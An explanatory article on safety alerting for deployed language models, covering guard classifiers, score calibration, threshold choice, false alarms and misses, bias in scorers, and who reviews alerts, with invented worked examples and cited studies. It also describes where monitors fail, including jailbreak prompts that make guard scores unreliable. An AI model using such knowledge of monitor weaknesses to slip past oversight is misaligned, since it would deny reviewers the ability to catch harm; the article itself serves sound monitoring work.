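# Automatic safety alerts for deployed language models: thresholds, false alarms and human response

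## What a safety alert is and who receives it

A safety alert is a notice to a person to review something a language model has written or received. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and many of the assistants on the websites of shops, banks and utilities. A busy assistant holds far more conversations than its owners could read, so they use software to screen them first. The software scores messages or whole conversations for toxicity, bias or breaches of policy, such as policies on threats, self-harm or fraud. When a score reaches a set value, the system can alert a person.

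Most of what researchers know about how people respond to alarms comes from laboratory experiments and from hospitals, control towers and computer-security teams, which have used automatic alarms for much longer than language-model developers have. Rather little of it comes from language models. Scoring is only the first step in the process, and a real danger can be missed at any later step.

### From a score to a decision

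In an invented example, a broadband company's assistant books engineer visits. A customer has stayed at home for two appointments that the engineer missed. When the assistant offers him a third, he writes that he will be ready for the engineer this time and has something waiting by the door.

The message goes to a guard classifier, a model that reads a prompt, a reply or a conversation and scores how likely, or how severe, a breach of a given rule is. For the company's rule against threats of violence, the classifier gives the message a score of 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. This score means an 83% chance of a threat only if somebody has checked that about 83 in every 100 messages with that score are threats.

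The company has set its threshold for threats, the score at which the system acts, at 0.80. So the system flags the message, marking it in the record. Nobody has been notified yet. The flag leads to an alert only when the system sends somebody a notice. At this company, the notice goes into a queue that two members of the operations team work through between other duties.

Forty minutes later one of them opens the alert. She reads the whole conversation and sees the two missed appointments, the address, and a visit booked for nine the next morning. The thing by the door might be a bat, or a faulty router that the customer wants to hand back. She can dismiss the alert, ring the customer, cancel the visit, send two engineers, or refer the case to the police. She can also leave it for the next shift, which may look much the same in the log as a considered decision to wait.

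If the threat was real, it was an incident, a breach or danger that the alert system exists to find, and the company could have missed it in several ways. The classifier might have scored the message at only 0.60 because it contains no violent word. The system might have stored the flag without notifying anyone. The alert might have sat in the queue until ten. The reviewer might have taken the message for a joke, or taken it seriously but found that nobody on duty had the authority to cancel a visit on those grounds. A better classifier would help with the first of these failures but do very little about the others.

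### Blocking, logging and alerting

The company could instead have used the same 0.83 score to block the message, so that the customer got a stock refusal, or to log it for later study. Some suppliers now sell the score separately from the action. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* documents one such service from Amazon's cloud-computing business, which only returns a number between 0 and 1 for each safety check. The company using the service chooses the threshold and whether to block the text, let it through, try again or send it to a person. Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service* described a similar choice, with severity levels instead of a continuous score. A company could filter content at medium and high severity and let low-severity content through. With Microsoft's approval, it could also choose "annotate only", which labels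 content without blocking it.

A company can also test a threshold by logging detections without blocking anything. In the example in AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a company sets its violence filter to the highest strength, which would block text even when the filter has low confidence that the text is violent. The company first runs the filter in "detect mode", which records a low-confidence detection but takes no action. The company can then see which harmless messages the filter would have blocked before it blocks any customer's messages.

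A threshold that works for blocking can still be a poor one for alerts, mostly because the mistakes affect different people. A wrong block immediately affects the customer, who can usually see that it has happened. A wrong log entry uses some storage and slightly reduces someone's privacy. A wrong alert takes up several minutes of a reviewer's time, leaving less for the next alert. If each review takes four minutes and the team has six hours a day for reviews, it can get through 90 alerts. A threshold that produces 400 alerts a day would leave 310 of them unread, whereas a log could easily store all 400.

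The order of the logging, alerting and blocking thresholds depends on the rule. If a customer tells the broadband assistant that he sees no reason to go on living, a refusal is about the worst reply he could get, but even a middling score is worth a person's attention. The alert threshold for self-harm should therefore be well below any blocking threshold. If a customer pastes a card number into the chat, the software should mask it on slight suspicion, and nobody needs to be alerted. A company that has adjusted its blocking until customers stopped complaining has therefore learned little about where to set its alerts. Blocking also affects only the text, so if the company had blocked the message about the thing by the door, the engineer would still have been due at nine.

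### Counting the errors

Suppose the assistant holds 10,000 conversations in a month and somebody knows the truth about every one, although no real company does.

| | Incident | No incident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 | 84 | 100 |
| No alert | 4 | 9,896 | 9,900 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

The 84 alerts with no incident behind them are false alarms, and the 4 incidents that raised no alert are misses. If the reviewer wrongly dismisses one of the 16 alerts that did have an incident behind them, that is a reviewer miss, which the table does not show.

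Sensitivity is the share of incidents that raise an alert, here 16 of 20 (80%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that raise an alert, here 84 of 9,980 (about 0.8%). Precision is the share of alerts that were raised by incidents, here 16 of 100 (16%). The base rate is the share of all conversations that are incidents, here 20 of 10,000 (0.2%).

The classifier raises a false alarm on fewer than one in a hundred harmless conversations, but about five in six of the alerts a reviewer receives are false alarms. This is because incidents are so rare that even a tiny share of the harmless conversations outnumbers them.

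In practice the company sees only the top row. Its reviewers read the 100 alerts, so it can calculate its precision if their judgements are sound. The 4 misses are among the 9,900 conversations that nobody reads, so the company cannot know its sensitivity until someone checks those conversations. This is likely to push thresholds up over time, because false alarms annoy people every day, while a miss may go unnoticed until it leads to a disaster.

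### Who gets the alert

The reviewer in the example works for the deployer, the organisation that puts the model in front of its users. AWS's *Troubleshooting and monitoring Amazon Bedrock Guardrails usage with Amazon CloudWatch* shows what tools such staff have, using the case of a finance firm that has built a chatbot for its employees. The firm can set an alarm to notify staff when its filters have intervened a certain number of times, or when one topic gets unusually heavy use. The alarm gives staff a count, and they have to search the logs for the conversations behind it, for instance everything under "financial advice". They can read whatever the firm has chosen to log, up to full prompts and replies, and they can change the thresholds.

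The model's provider, the company that built it, may run a second alert chain. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes one for ChatGPT. Classifiers, blocklists and other automated tools flag an account or a conversation. Trained reviewers then assess the exchange, the surrounding conversation and relevant patterns in the user's behaviour over time, under limits on access and confidentiality. They can dismiss the case, escalate it for a deeper investigation or ban the user, who can appeal. When conversations point to an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police. These reviewers have more practice with threats than a broadband company's operations team, but much less local knowledge. A provider that supplies the model for another firm's assistant will often know the firm but not the customer's name.

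Parents and trusted contacts see almost nothing of the conversation, but they may be in the next room. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, a parent who has linked accounts with a teenager may get a notice in three situations: reviewers find a serious self-harm concern, reviewers find behaviour that may accompany disordered eating, or OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over conversations relating to acts of violence. The notice briefly describes the type of concern and, where available, lists sources of support. It contains no transcript, and OpenAI's support staff will not supply one. The parent can talk to the child or call the emergency services. The teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, which ends the notices, although the parent learns of this.

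OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional alert for adult users. The user nominates one adult, who has to accept. If the automated systems detect talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that the contact may be notified and suggests ways for the user to get in touch first. A small team then reviews the case, aiming to do so within an hour. If the team shares the concern, the contact gets a short message that gives the general reason and asks them to check in.

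OpenAI accepts in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that it will sometimes alert a parent when there is no real danger, and judges this better than staying silent. But parents should see a much smaller proportion of false alarms than the reviewers do, because an alert reaches a parent only after passing both the software's threshold and the reviewers' judgement. The announcement gives no error rates for either stage, so the size of the difference is unknown.

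The police have powers the other recipients lack, such as going to an address and detaining someone, but they start with only what the provider or deployer passes on. That information may be incomplete, because OpenAI does not require a user to have specified the target, means and timing of an attack before it makes a referral. A school that gives its pupils an assistant is itself a deployer, and its staff may be able to read the logs. Otherwise, a school knows only what someone tells it about a pupil's private chats. In describing whom it contacts, OpenAI mentions parents, trusted contacts and the police, but not schools.

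### No agreed way to run the chain

Each of these organisations has largely had to work out its own procedure. The best evidence for this is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March as AI 800-4. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One had 33 experts from federal agencies, another had 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and the largest had 157 attendees, including companies that host models and companies that build on them. The team also reviewed 87 papers, starting with 23 and finding the rest through citations and attendees' suggestions. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme.

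Attendees said they lacked standards for judging their monitoring, a complaint that recurs in the papers. Many were unsure what to measure. They wanted "deviation thresholds", values at which a departure from normal performance would trigger a correction or a review. They raised this more about systems that stop working as intended than about dangerous conversations. They also lacked reliable labels showing which outputs were right or wrong, and the columns of the invented table depend on such labels.

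The later steps of the chain looked no more reliable. One attendee found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Another asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" The broadband reviewer faces this problem when she believes the threat but cannot cancel the visit. Attendees also told Rao and colleagues that many organisations do not monitor for breaches of their own terms of service, so those organisations also lack the chain's first step.

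This is evidence about what practitioners find hard, not about how common each difficulty is. NIST invited the participants to the two smaller workshops, nobody recorded the sessions, and the quotations come from notes. The discussions covered every kind of monitoring, from server downtime to effects on society, and compliance with rules and policies took up one of the smaller shares. The review of papers stopped in June 2025, before OpenAI introduced its notices to parents and trusted contacts.

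Rao and colleagues cite a complaint that developers disclose little about how they respond to policy violations or whether users can appeal. OpenAI now describes its stages of review and its appeals process, but it does not publish how many conversations its systems flag, how many its reviewers dismiss, or how many reach the police.

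## How toxicity, bias and policy-violation scores are made

Several different kinds of software could have produced the 0.83 for the broadband customer's message about the thing by the door. Most scorers are trained text classifiers, language models that compare a text with a written policy, or fixed lists of words and patterns. A 0.83 from one kind does not mean the same as a 0.83 from another, and a word list cannot really produce such a score.

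### Classifiers, judges and word lists

A trained text classifier learns from labelled examples. *Detectors for Safe and Reliable LLMs* (Achintalwar, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2024) describes how IBM Research builds small classifiers, which it calls detectors. The team collects text labelled for a single harm, such as explicit hate. For harms with few examples, such as social stigma, the team uses a language model to write more, then labels them by hand. It then trains a compact model of the BERT type, which reads text but does not write any, until the output separates the harmful examples from the harmless ones. The finished detector takes a message or reply and returns a label with a score. It has around 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) instead of several billion, so a company can run it on every message.

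Larger classifiers score many harms at once. OpenAI's *Moderation* describes a free service that scores text or images from 0 to 1 in each of 13 categories and gives a yes-or-no flag for each category. The service scores a frame from a war film 0.86 for violence, 0.38 for graphic violence and about 0.001 for harassment, and flags only violence. OpenAI warns that an assistant's refusal of a harmful request can also be flagged, because it discusses the harm.

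A language model can also act as a judge. The operator puts the written policy and the conversation into one prompt and asks whether the conversation breaks the policy. Some guard classifiers, such as Meta's Llama Guard, are language models with extra training for this task, but a general-purpose model can also be used. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain how the answer becomes a number. Before writing a word, a language model computes a raw value, called a logit, for every word it could write next. The software keeps only the logits for "safe" and "unsafe", raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each, and divides the "unsafe" result by the sum of the two. If the logits for the broadband message are 3.1 for "unsafe" and 1.5 for "safe", the score is 22.2 / (22.2 + 4.5), or 0.83.

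This number measures how strongly the model favours one word over another, and it can depend on prompt details unrelated to the message. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, had language models answer A to flag a text and B to let it through, then swapped the letters for four models on three sets of texts. In 4 of the 12 combinations, the swap reversed whether the model leaned towards false alarms or towards misses. Rewording the instruction did so in only one of the 12.

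Word lists involve no judgement of this sort. *Azure Content Safety*, a page of Mozilla.ai's software documentation, describes how customers of Microsoft's moderation service can add their own lists of banned terms. The check is only whether a term appears in the text, so the natural output is yes or no, or perhaps a count of matches. Lists and patterns work well for things with a fixed form, such as card numbers, but badly for ordinary speech. Microsoft gives "Thanks, I had a blast! You are the bomb!" as an example of safe text, but any list containing "bomb" would match it. The same list would find nothing in the message about the thing by the door.

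### Probability and severity

A score can express how likely a text is to break a rule, or how bad the breach would be. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes filters that return both scores, each from 0 to 1, for every reply from a Gemini model. One blocked reply in Google's examples has a 0.95 probability of being dangerous content but a severity of only 0.43, which Google counts as medium. A text can also have a low probability but a high severity, which is probably the more important case for an alert system. For example, the broadband customer may only have a faulty router by the door, but if he has a bat, he could badly hurt an engineer.

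Microsoft grades only severity. Under violence, it rates the opinion that physical punishment does children no harm as low, advice on killing a stranger without getting caught as medium, and a plan to blow up a hospital as high. The levels don't reflect how likely the writer is to mean it. A company that alerts only on "high" will get alerts about lurid messages, including some jokes, and may miss a vague message from someone who is serious.

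Operators can easily confuse the two scales because the settings look alike. In Google's web console, the most lenient active setting blocks a reply only when its harm probability is high. In the programming interface, the equivalent setting by default blocks a reply when either its harm probability or its harm severity is high. A reply with low probability and high severity would therefore pass in the console but be blocked in the programming interface.

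OpenAI calls its scores the model's "confidence" that a text belongs in a category. In *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, the company says it calibrated them to reflect how likely the match is. Liu and colleagues, however, left commercial services out of their tests because they thought users could not simply read such scores as probabilities. Flagging is a separate decision, and OpenAI's cutoff is not necessarily 0.5. In a forum post, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a developer reported that the service had flagged an image for violence at 0.35. Salesforce, a business-software company, tells developers in *Toxicity Scoring with Models API* that an unflagged text may still be toxic.

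The meaning of a score can also change after a company has built an alert around it. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its service, and tells developers that rules based on its scores may need recalibration. Google does not change the configurable filter for a model version it has already released. Researchers had this problem with Perspective API, a toxicity scorer from Google's Jigsaw unit that had become the standard tool in their field. Hartmann et al. (2026) point out that Jigsaw updated the model from time to time without numbering the versions or disclosing the changes. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service, so any alert still using Perspective will soon need another scorer.

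### When a score of 0.8 means 80%

A scorer is well calibrated if its scores match the observed share of breaches. Suppose the broadband company sorts 1,000 test messages, half of them real threats, by score.

| Score band | Messages | Average score | Real threats | Share that are threats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 400 | 0.05 | 60 | 15% | 10 points |
| Middle | 100 | 0.50 | 40 | 40% | 10 points |
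| High | 500 | 0.95 | 400 | 80% | 15 points |

Researchers usually summarise such a table as the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap weighted by the number of messages in each band. Here it is 0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.5 × 15, or 12.5 points. The scorer is overconfident at both ends. It is nearly sure about messages in the high band when a fifth of them are harmless, and nearly sure that the low band is harmless when it contains 60 threats. (Published figures use the scorer's confidence in whichever label it chose, so a threat score of 0.05 counts as 95% confidence in "safe".)

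The invented scorer is similar to real ones. Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 public datasets and found that most were overconfident. For several, most predictions had a confidence above 90%. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for judging prompts and 11.4% for judging replies, and the researchers regard anything over 10% as poor. ECE also varied widely between datasets. Llama Guard 3, a later version of Meta's model, had an ECE of 7.6% on one set of prompts and 33.4% on another.

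Temperature scaling partly corrects miscalibrated scores and takes little computation. The operator converts each score p into log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), divides by a single number called the temperature, and converts back. With a temperature of 2, the invented scorer's 0.95 becomes 0.81, its 0.05 becomes 0.19, and its 0.50 stays the same. The ECE falls from 12.5 points to about 3. Hu fitted one temperature to each of six general-purpose models and cut their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.

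Temperature scaling does not change how messages rank by score, so it does not make a scorer better at telling threats from jokes. It can still change which messages trigger an alert. At a temperature of 2, the broadband message's score drops from 0.83 to 0.69. If the company left its threshold at 0.80, the scorer would no longer flag the message. To keep the same alerts, the company would have to lower the threshold at the same time.

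A well-calibrated model can also miss most harmful texts. Hu tested all the models on about 1,400 texts from seven benchmarks, half harmful and half harmless. Of the five models in the main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), at 12.7%, but the highest miss rate, at 54%. Llama-3.1-8B had the opposite problem and flagged 85% of the harmless texts. These are small open models, several generations old, but OpenAI's newer GPT-5.4 mini showed a milder form of the same trade-off, flagging 9.7% of harmless texts and missing 19.4% of harmful ones. Four dedicated guard models raised fewer false alarms on average than the general-purpose models and were better calibrated.

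Newer designs have reduced expected calibration error (ECE) further. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, built a guard that hides parts of the text and measures how well it can fill them in, first assuming the text is safe and then assuming it is unsafe. The score depends on which assumption works better. Its ECE was 8.75%, against 13.84% for Qwen3Guard, a guard of the usual kind. Other developments have made scores less useful for alerts. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a guard for text and images that only outputs a label with one that reasons in writing first. The label-only guard had an ECE of 4.3%, or 1.5% after temperature scaling. For the reasoning guard, 99.8% of scores were at 0 or 1, so an operator who wants slightly fewer alerts can do little by moving the threshold. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the reasoning guard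 kept only about a tenth of its sensitivity.

Even an excellent ECE on a benchmark may be a poor guide to calibration on live traffic, because harmful texts are far more common in benchmarks. Lek and colleagues, for instance, turn their guard's output into a probability by assuming that safe and unsafe texts are equally frequent. A score of 0.83 then means odds of nearly 5 to 1 that the message is a breach. The invented month of 10,000 conversations had 499 harmless ones for every incident. If the messages otherwise resemble the test set, the odds fall to about 5 to 499, so only about 1% of messages with that score would be incidents. The score can still rank messages sensibly, but the company has to check it against a sample of its own conversations before reading it as a probability.

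### New topics, attacks and languages

Scorers tend to do worse on text unlike their training examples. IBM's researchers trained their detectors mostly on short texts and found that the detectors handled long replies poorly. They also tried the detectors in an internal laboratory with more than 25,000 users, who found that the implicit-hate detector often labelled innocent text as harmful. The team then used conformal prediction, which can return both labels as plausible instead of forcing a choice. When the detector abstained on those texts, its F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, rose by 4% on the rest. Part of the rise comes from leaving out the hard cases, which somebody would still have to read in an alert system.

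Some topics are much harder to score than others. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area under the precision-recall curve for each category, which summarises how well a scorer combines precision and sensitivity across all thresholds. A perfect scorer gets 1. OpenAI's scorer got 0.950 for sexual content, 0.826 for intent to self-harm and 0.637 for threatening harassment. Part of the gap may be because threats were rarer in the test data, which lowers this measure. OpenAI ran the tests in September 2024 but published the document in June 2026.

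A guard's policy may also not cover the danger. ShieldGemma, Google's open guard model, missed 50.2% of the harmful texts in Hu's comparison, in large part because its policy covers only four types of harm. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5%. Before buying a guard for its low false-alarm rate, a company should probably check which of the company's rules the guard was trained on.

Deliberate attacks can make a guard's scores unreliable even when its verdicts remain accurate. Liu and colleagues tested guards on jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's safety training. The guard WildGuard reached an F1 score of 92.8% in judging these prompts, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 34.9%. An operator could have relied on its yes-or-no verdicts but would have been misled by sorting alerts by score. Calibration can also depend on which model the assistant uses. Llama Guard 2 had an ECE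 of 5.8% on replies from Qwen and 39.4% on replies from Zephyr. A company that replaces its assistant's model may therefore need to recalibrate the guard, even if the guard itself has not changed.

Most public evidence on how accurate these scores are in different languages comes from the suppliers. Microsoft trained and tested its text filters in eight languages: English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. It tells customers that accuracy may vary in other languages and that they should run their own tests. OpenAI says that its latest moderation model is more accurate than the previous one across forty languages, but doesn't give a figure for each. Salesforce acknowledges trouble with region-specific language, which can affect speakers of a language the scorer officially supports. Hu's benchmark is entirely in English. A company with many Polish- or Urdu-speaking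 customers therefore has little evidence of how accurate the scores are for them until it has someone label a sample of their messages.

### Why bias needs a comparison

A scorer can often recognise toxicity in a single message. A single sentence can also express prejudice, and IBM's stigma detector looks for statements such as a refusal to hire a babysitter because of her facial scars. Unequal treatment is harder to see because each reply may look reasonable on its own. If the broadband assistant politely refuses to rebook a visit for a customer with a Polish name, the reply doesn't show whether a customer with an English name would have got the appointment. The Alan Turing Institute's *Toxicity Detection* therefore refers readers who want to assess bias to other techniques, which compare groups.

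Suppose the assistant refuses 6% of requests from one group of customers and 9% from another. The difference between the rates is 3 percentage points, and the ratio is 9/6, or 1.5. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses the difference to measure departures from demographic parity, which requires a system to make a given decision equally often for each group.

A ratio depends on which outcome the company counts. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) defines disparate impact as a ratio of favourable outcomes, where a value near 1 indicates similar treatment. The assistant grants 94% of requests from the first group and 91% from the second, so the ratio is 91/94, or 0.97. An alert on this ratio would probably not go off, but an alert on the refusal ratio of 1.5 might well do so for the same conversations. Ratios also exaggerate gaps between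 very small rates. Refusal rates of 0.1% and 0.3% differ by a factor of three but by only 0.2 percentage points, and a handful of conversations could account for that.

A gap in refusal rates between two groups doesn't show that the assistant is unfair, because the groups may have asked for different things. For example, two groups might each send 1,000 requests. In the first group, the assistant refuses all 40 fraud attempts and 20 of the 960 honest requests. In the second, it refuses all 70 fraud attempts and 20 of the 930 honest requests. The overall refusal rates are 6% and 9%, but the rates for honest requests are 2.1% and 2.2%. To tell whether a gap comes from unfair treatment or from different requests, the company needs labels that show which requests deserved a refusal.

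Comparing groups also requires knowing who belongs to each one, and most companies do not ask. They can guess from names, language or location, but wrong guesses distort the result. Suppose two groups of equal size have true rates of 6% and 9%. If the company assigns a random fifth of each group to the other, the measured rates become 6.6% and 8.4%, and the difference shrinks from 3 points to 1.8. Guesses based on dialect could instead exaggerate the difference, if the assistant refuses customers who write in dialect most often. Inferring ethnicity or religion also creates sensitive data about people who never offered it.

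The company can avoid the guessing by sending the assistant pairs of test requests that are identical except for a name or a group. This isolates the effect of that difference quite well, but staff write the requests, so the test will not detect problems that arise from the way real customers write.

### Scorers that treat groups unequally

The scorer can itself be biased, producing more false alarms for some groups and more misses for others. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021), a DeepMind study, used Perspective to measure how far various methods reduced toxic output. Before these methods were applied, human raters and Perspective largely agreed about which texts were toxic. After the strongest methods were applied, the texts that Perspective scored above 0.75 still averaged about 0.85, but human ratings of them had dropped almost to zero. Many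 of these high-scoring texts mentioned identity groups. For one modified model, 30.2% of them contained the word "gay".

Once most of the truly toxic text is gone, the high scores that remain are largely the scorer's mistakes. For the same reason, a company that sets alerts on a well-behaved assistant's replies will probably get mostly false alarms.

Later scorers still have this problem. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries from four datasets to five commercial moderation services. The services often relied on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. They flagged too much material about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, including slurs that the targeted groups had reclaimed and replies that argued against hate. They also missed too much coded hate, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services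 did slightly better than the others. A company cannot fix both errors by moving the threshold, because lowering it would catch more coded hate but also flag more harmless material.

Hu's examples show the same two errors in language models used as judges. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B flagged a sentence from someone who had found coming out to their parents hard but freeing. OLMo-2-7B did not flag the statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. Hu did not report error rates by group, so the examples don't show how often these errors affect each group.

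OpenAI acknowledges that its moderation models may be biased in the same way, because their training data are. To partly correct this, it wrote template sentences such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled in the subject with either a demographic group or an object, so that the training data would include the same wording in hateful and harmless forms. Adding 69,000 artificial examples to the training data of an earlier version raised its average precision-recall score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. This score measures overall performance, so the increase does not show how much the gap between groups narrowed.

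Some inequality would remain even if the scorer ignored identity terms altogether. In 2017 Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, pointed out that four quantities are tied together for any classifier:

false-positive rate = (base rate / (1 − base rate)) × ((1 − precision) / precision) × sensitivity

If two groups have different base rates, they cannot also have equal precision, equal sensitivity and equal false-positive rates, unless the classifier makes no false alarms or finds no incidents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this with a simulation of 20,000 people in two equal groups. The simulation was not about toxicity, but the point applies to any score. At a common threshold of 0.50, precision was similar in the two groups, at 73.1% and 68.5%, but the false-positive rates were 26.7% and 9.3%. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 raised its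 false-positive rate to 26.9% and cut its miss rate from 52.6% to 26.6%, close to the first group's 28.2%. The groups had nearly equal error rates only when the system used a different threshold for each, and this caused many more false alarms in the second group.

Reviewers would struggle to notice such a gap because they see only alerts. In the simulation, about seven in ten alerts were correct for either group, so the queue would look fair. Yet harmless people in the first group were nearly three times as likely to be in it as those in the second. When incidents are rare, a company can estimate the gap by dividing each group's false alarms by its total number of conversations, but it has to know or guess which group each customer belongs to.

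## Setting the threshold between false alarms and missed incidents

The threshold largely determines which conversations a person will read. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse*, for example, describes an expert review that happens only when a classifier has flagged possible abuse. Lowering the threshold catches more incidents but also causes more false alarms. When incidents are rare, each additional incident caught can bring hundreds of false alarms.

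### A million conversations a day

In an invented example, an assistant holds 1,000,000 conversations a day, and 100 of them are incidents. Its operator is choosing between two thresholds for the same classifier. The looser threshold gives a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, while the stricter one gives 80% and 0.1%. As before, one reviewer can review 90 alerts in a six-hour day.

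| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that raise an alert | 95 | 80 |
| Misses | 5 | 20 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | about 1,000 |
| All alerts | 10,094 | about 1,080 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 7.4% |
| Reviewers needed | 113 | 12 |

At the looser threshold, reviewers would find one incident in every 106 alerts, so a reviewer could easily read for a day without seeing one. The stricter threshold needs about a tenth of the staff but misses 20 incidents a day instead of 5. Moving from the stricter to the looser threshold would find 15 more incidents a day and add about 9,000 false alarms, or 600 for each extra incident, which would take 40 hours to read.

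Real incidents can be as rare as in the example. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of a mental-health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and 0.05% show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The shares of users are higher. In a given week, about 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

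These small shares represent many people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, and 0.15% of 900 million is 1.35 million. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of the other users would flag about 9 million of them a week.

An operator can work out its precision from three numbers:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

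The table below applies the two invented thresholds to three of OpenAI's base rates.

| Base rate | Precision, looser threshold | Precision, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (messages, psychosis or mania) | 0.9% | 7.4% |
| 0.05% (messages, suicidal thoughts or intent) | 4.5% | 28.6% |
| 0.15% (weekly users, suicidal planning or intent) | 12.5% | 54.6% |

The classifier's error rates are the same in every row, so a supplier's precision figure is of little use to a customer with a different base rate. The operator also has to measure the error rates and the base rate in the same unit. The operator cannot apply a per-message false-positive rate directly to users, because one person may send hundreds of messages a week.

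OpenAI's percentages count signs of trouble, not confirmed emergencies, and the company warns that they may change materially as its methods improve. When events are rare, false positives can outnumber real cases, which makes the events hard to count as well as hard to alert on. If the operator in the example counted every flag at the looser threshold as an incident, it would estimate the base rate at 1%, a hundred times the true figure. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It accepts some false positives in order to find a useful share of the unsafe conversations.

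### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

Most people would probably accept 40 more hours of reading to find one more threat to kill someone, but not to find one more insult. If the scores are calibrated, an operator can turn such a judgement into a threshold.

Let p be the probability that a conversation is an incident, C_false the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss. If the system raises an alert, there is a probability of 1 − p that the alert is false, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. If the system stays silent, the expected cost is p × C_miss. An alert is the cheaper choice when

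(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The threshold depends only on how many times worse a missed threat is than a false alarm, so nobody has to put a monetary value on a missed threat. If a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is a 1/501 probability of a real threat, or about 0.2%. The system should then raise an alert even for a conversation that is 99.7% likely to be harmless.

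The 0.2% cut applies to each conversation separately, not to the average alert in the queue. Precision at the looser threshold is 0.94%, nearly five times the cut, but most of the incidents it catches would also have raised an alert at the stricter threshold. The 9,014 alerts that only the looser threshold raises contain 15 incidents, or 0.17%, just under the cut. If a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as 500, the daily total is 12,499 (9,999 + 2,500) at the looser threshold and 11,000 (1,000 + 10,000) at the stricter one, where lower is better. The best threshold probably lies between them, because some of those 9,014 conversations will have an incident probability above 0.2% and others will fall well below it.

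Low precision therefore doesn't prove that a threshold is wrong. At the stricter threshold, more than nine in ten alerts are false, but avoiding missed incidents may still be worth that many false alarms.

An operator can also use the rule in reverse to see what an existing threshold implies. On a calibrated score, a threshold of t makes sense if a miss is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm. *Flagging thresholds*, documentation from the commercial moderation service Moderation API, gives a default of 0.5, which would mean the two mistakes are equally bad. That may be about right for mild rudeness on a forum. The broadband company's threshold of 0.80 would mean that wasting four minutes of a reviewer's time is four times as bad as missing a threat of violence.

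The company surely doesn't believe this. Its 0.80 probably doesn't mean an 80% probability on live traffic, where incidents are much rarer than the rate built into guards such as Lek and colleagues'. In the million-conversation example, a score of 0.95 from such a guard would mean a real probability of about 0.2%. An operator who calculated that alerts should start at a probability of 0.2%, and so set the guard's threshold to 0.002, could be flooded with alerts. The right setting would be near 0.95.

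The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every real incident they are alerted to and prevent the harm. If they do so only half the time, an alert on a real incident saves only half of C_miss on average, and the threshold doubles to about 0.4%. The system should therefore raise fewer alerts when reviewers are less reliable, because each alert prevents less harm. The rule also assigns a false alarm the same cost however many alerts are waiting, although a long queue delays and degrades the review of every alert in it.

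The hardest part is choosing the ratio of 500. It may help to ask whether the organisation would have staff read for about 33 hours to find one more incident. Each false alarm also means that a stranger has read somebody's private conversation, and an operator that counts only its own staff's time will set the threshold too low. The ratio differs between rules, so self-harm, fraud and rudeness each need their own threshold.

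### Targets, quotas and review bands

An operator who cannot settle on a ratio could fix the sensitivity instead. They might require the system to find 95% of incidents and accept however many alerts that takes. A regulator would find such a target easy to understand, but the operator gives up control of the workload. Gaining the last few percentage points can add many false alarms. In the example, going from 80% to 95% multiplies them by ten.

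The operator also needs labelled incidents to set the target, but these are scarce. If a classifier finds 19 of 20 test incidents, its measured sensitivity is 95%, but the true figure could plausibly be from about 76% to 99%. Sensitivity is even harder to measure in live use.

Setting the threshold by the number of staff avoids this difficulty. Twelve reviewers can read 1,080 alerts a day, so the system could send them the 1,080 highest-scoring conversations each day. The team then never receives more alerts than it can read, and the scores don't need to be calibrated as long as they rank conversations sensibly.

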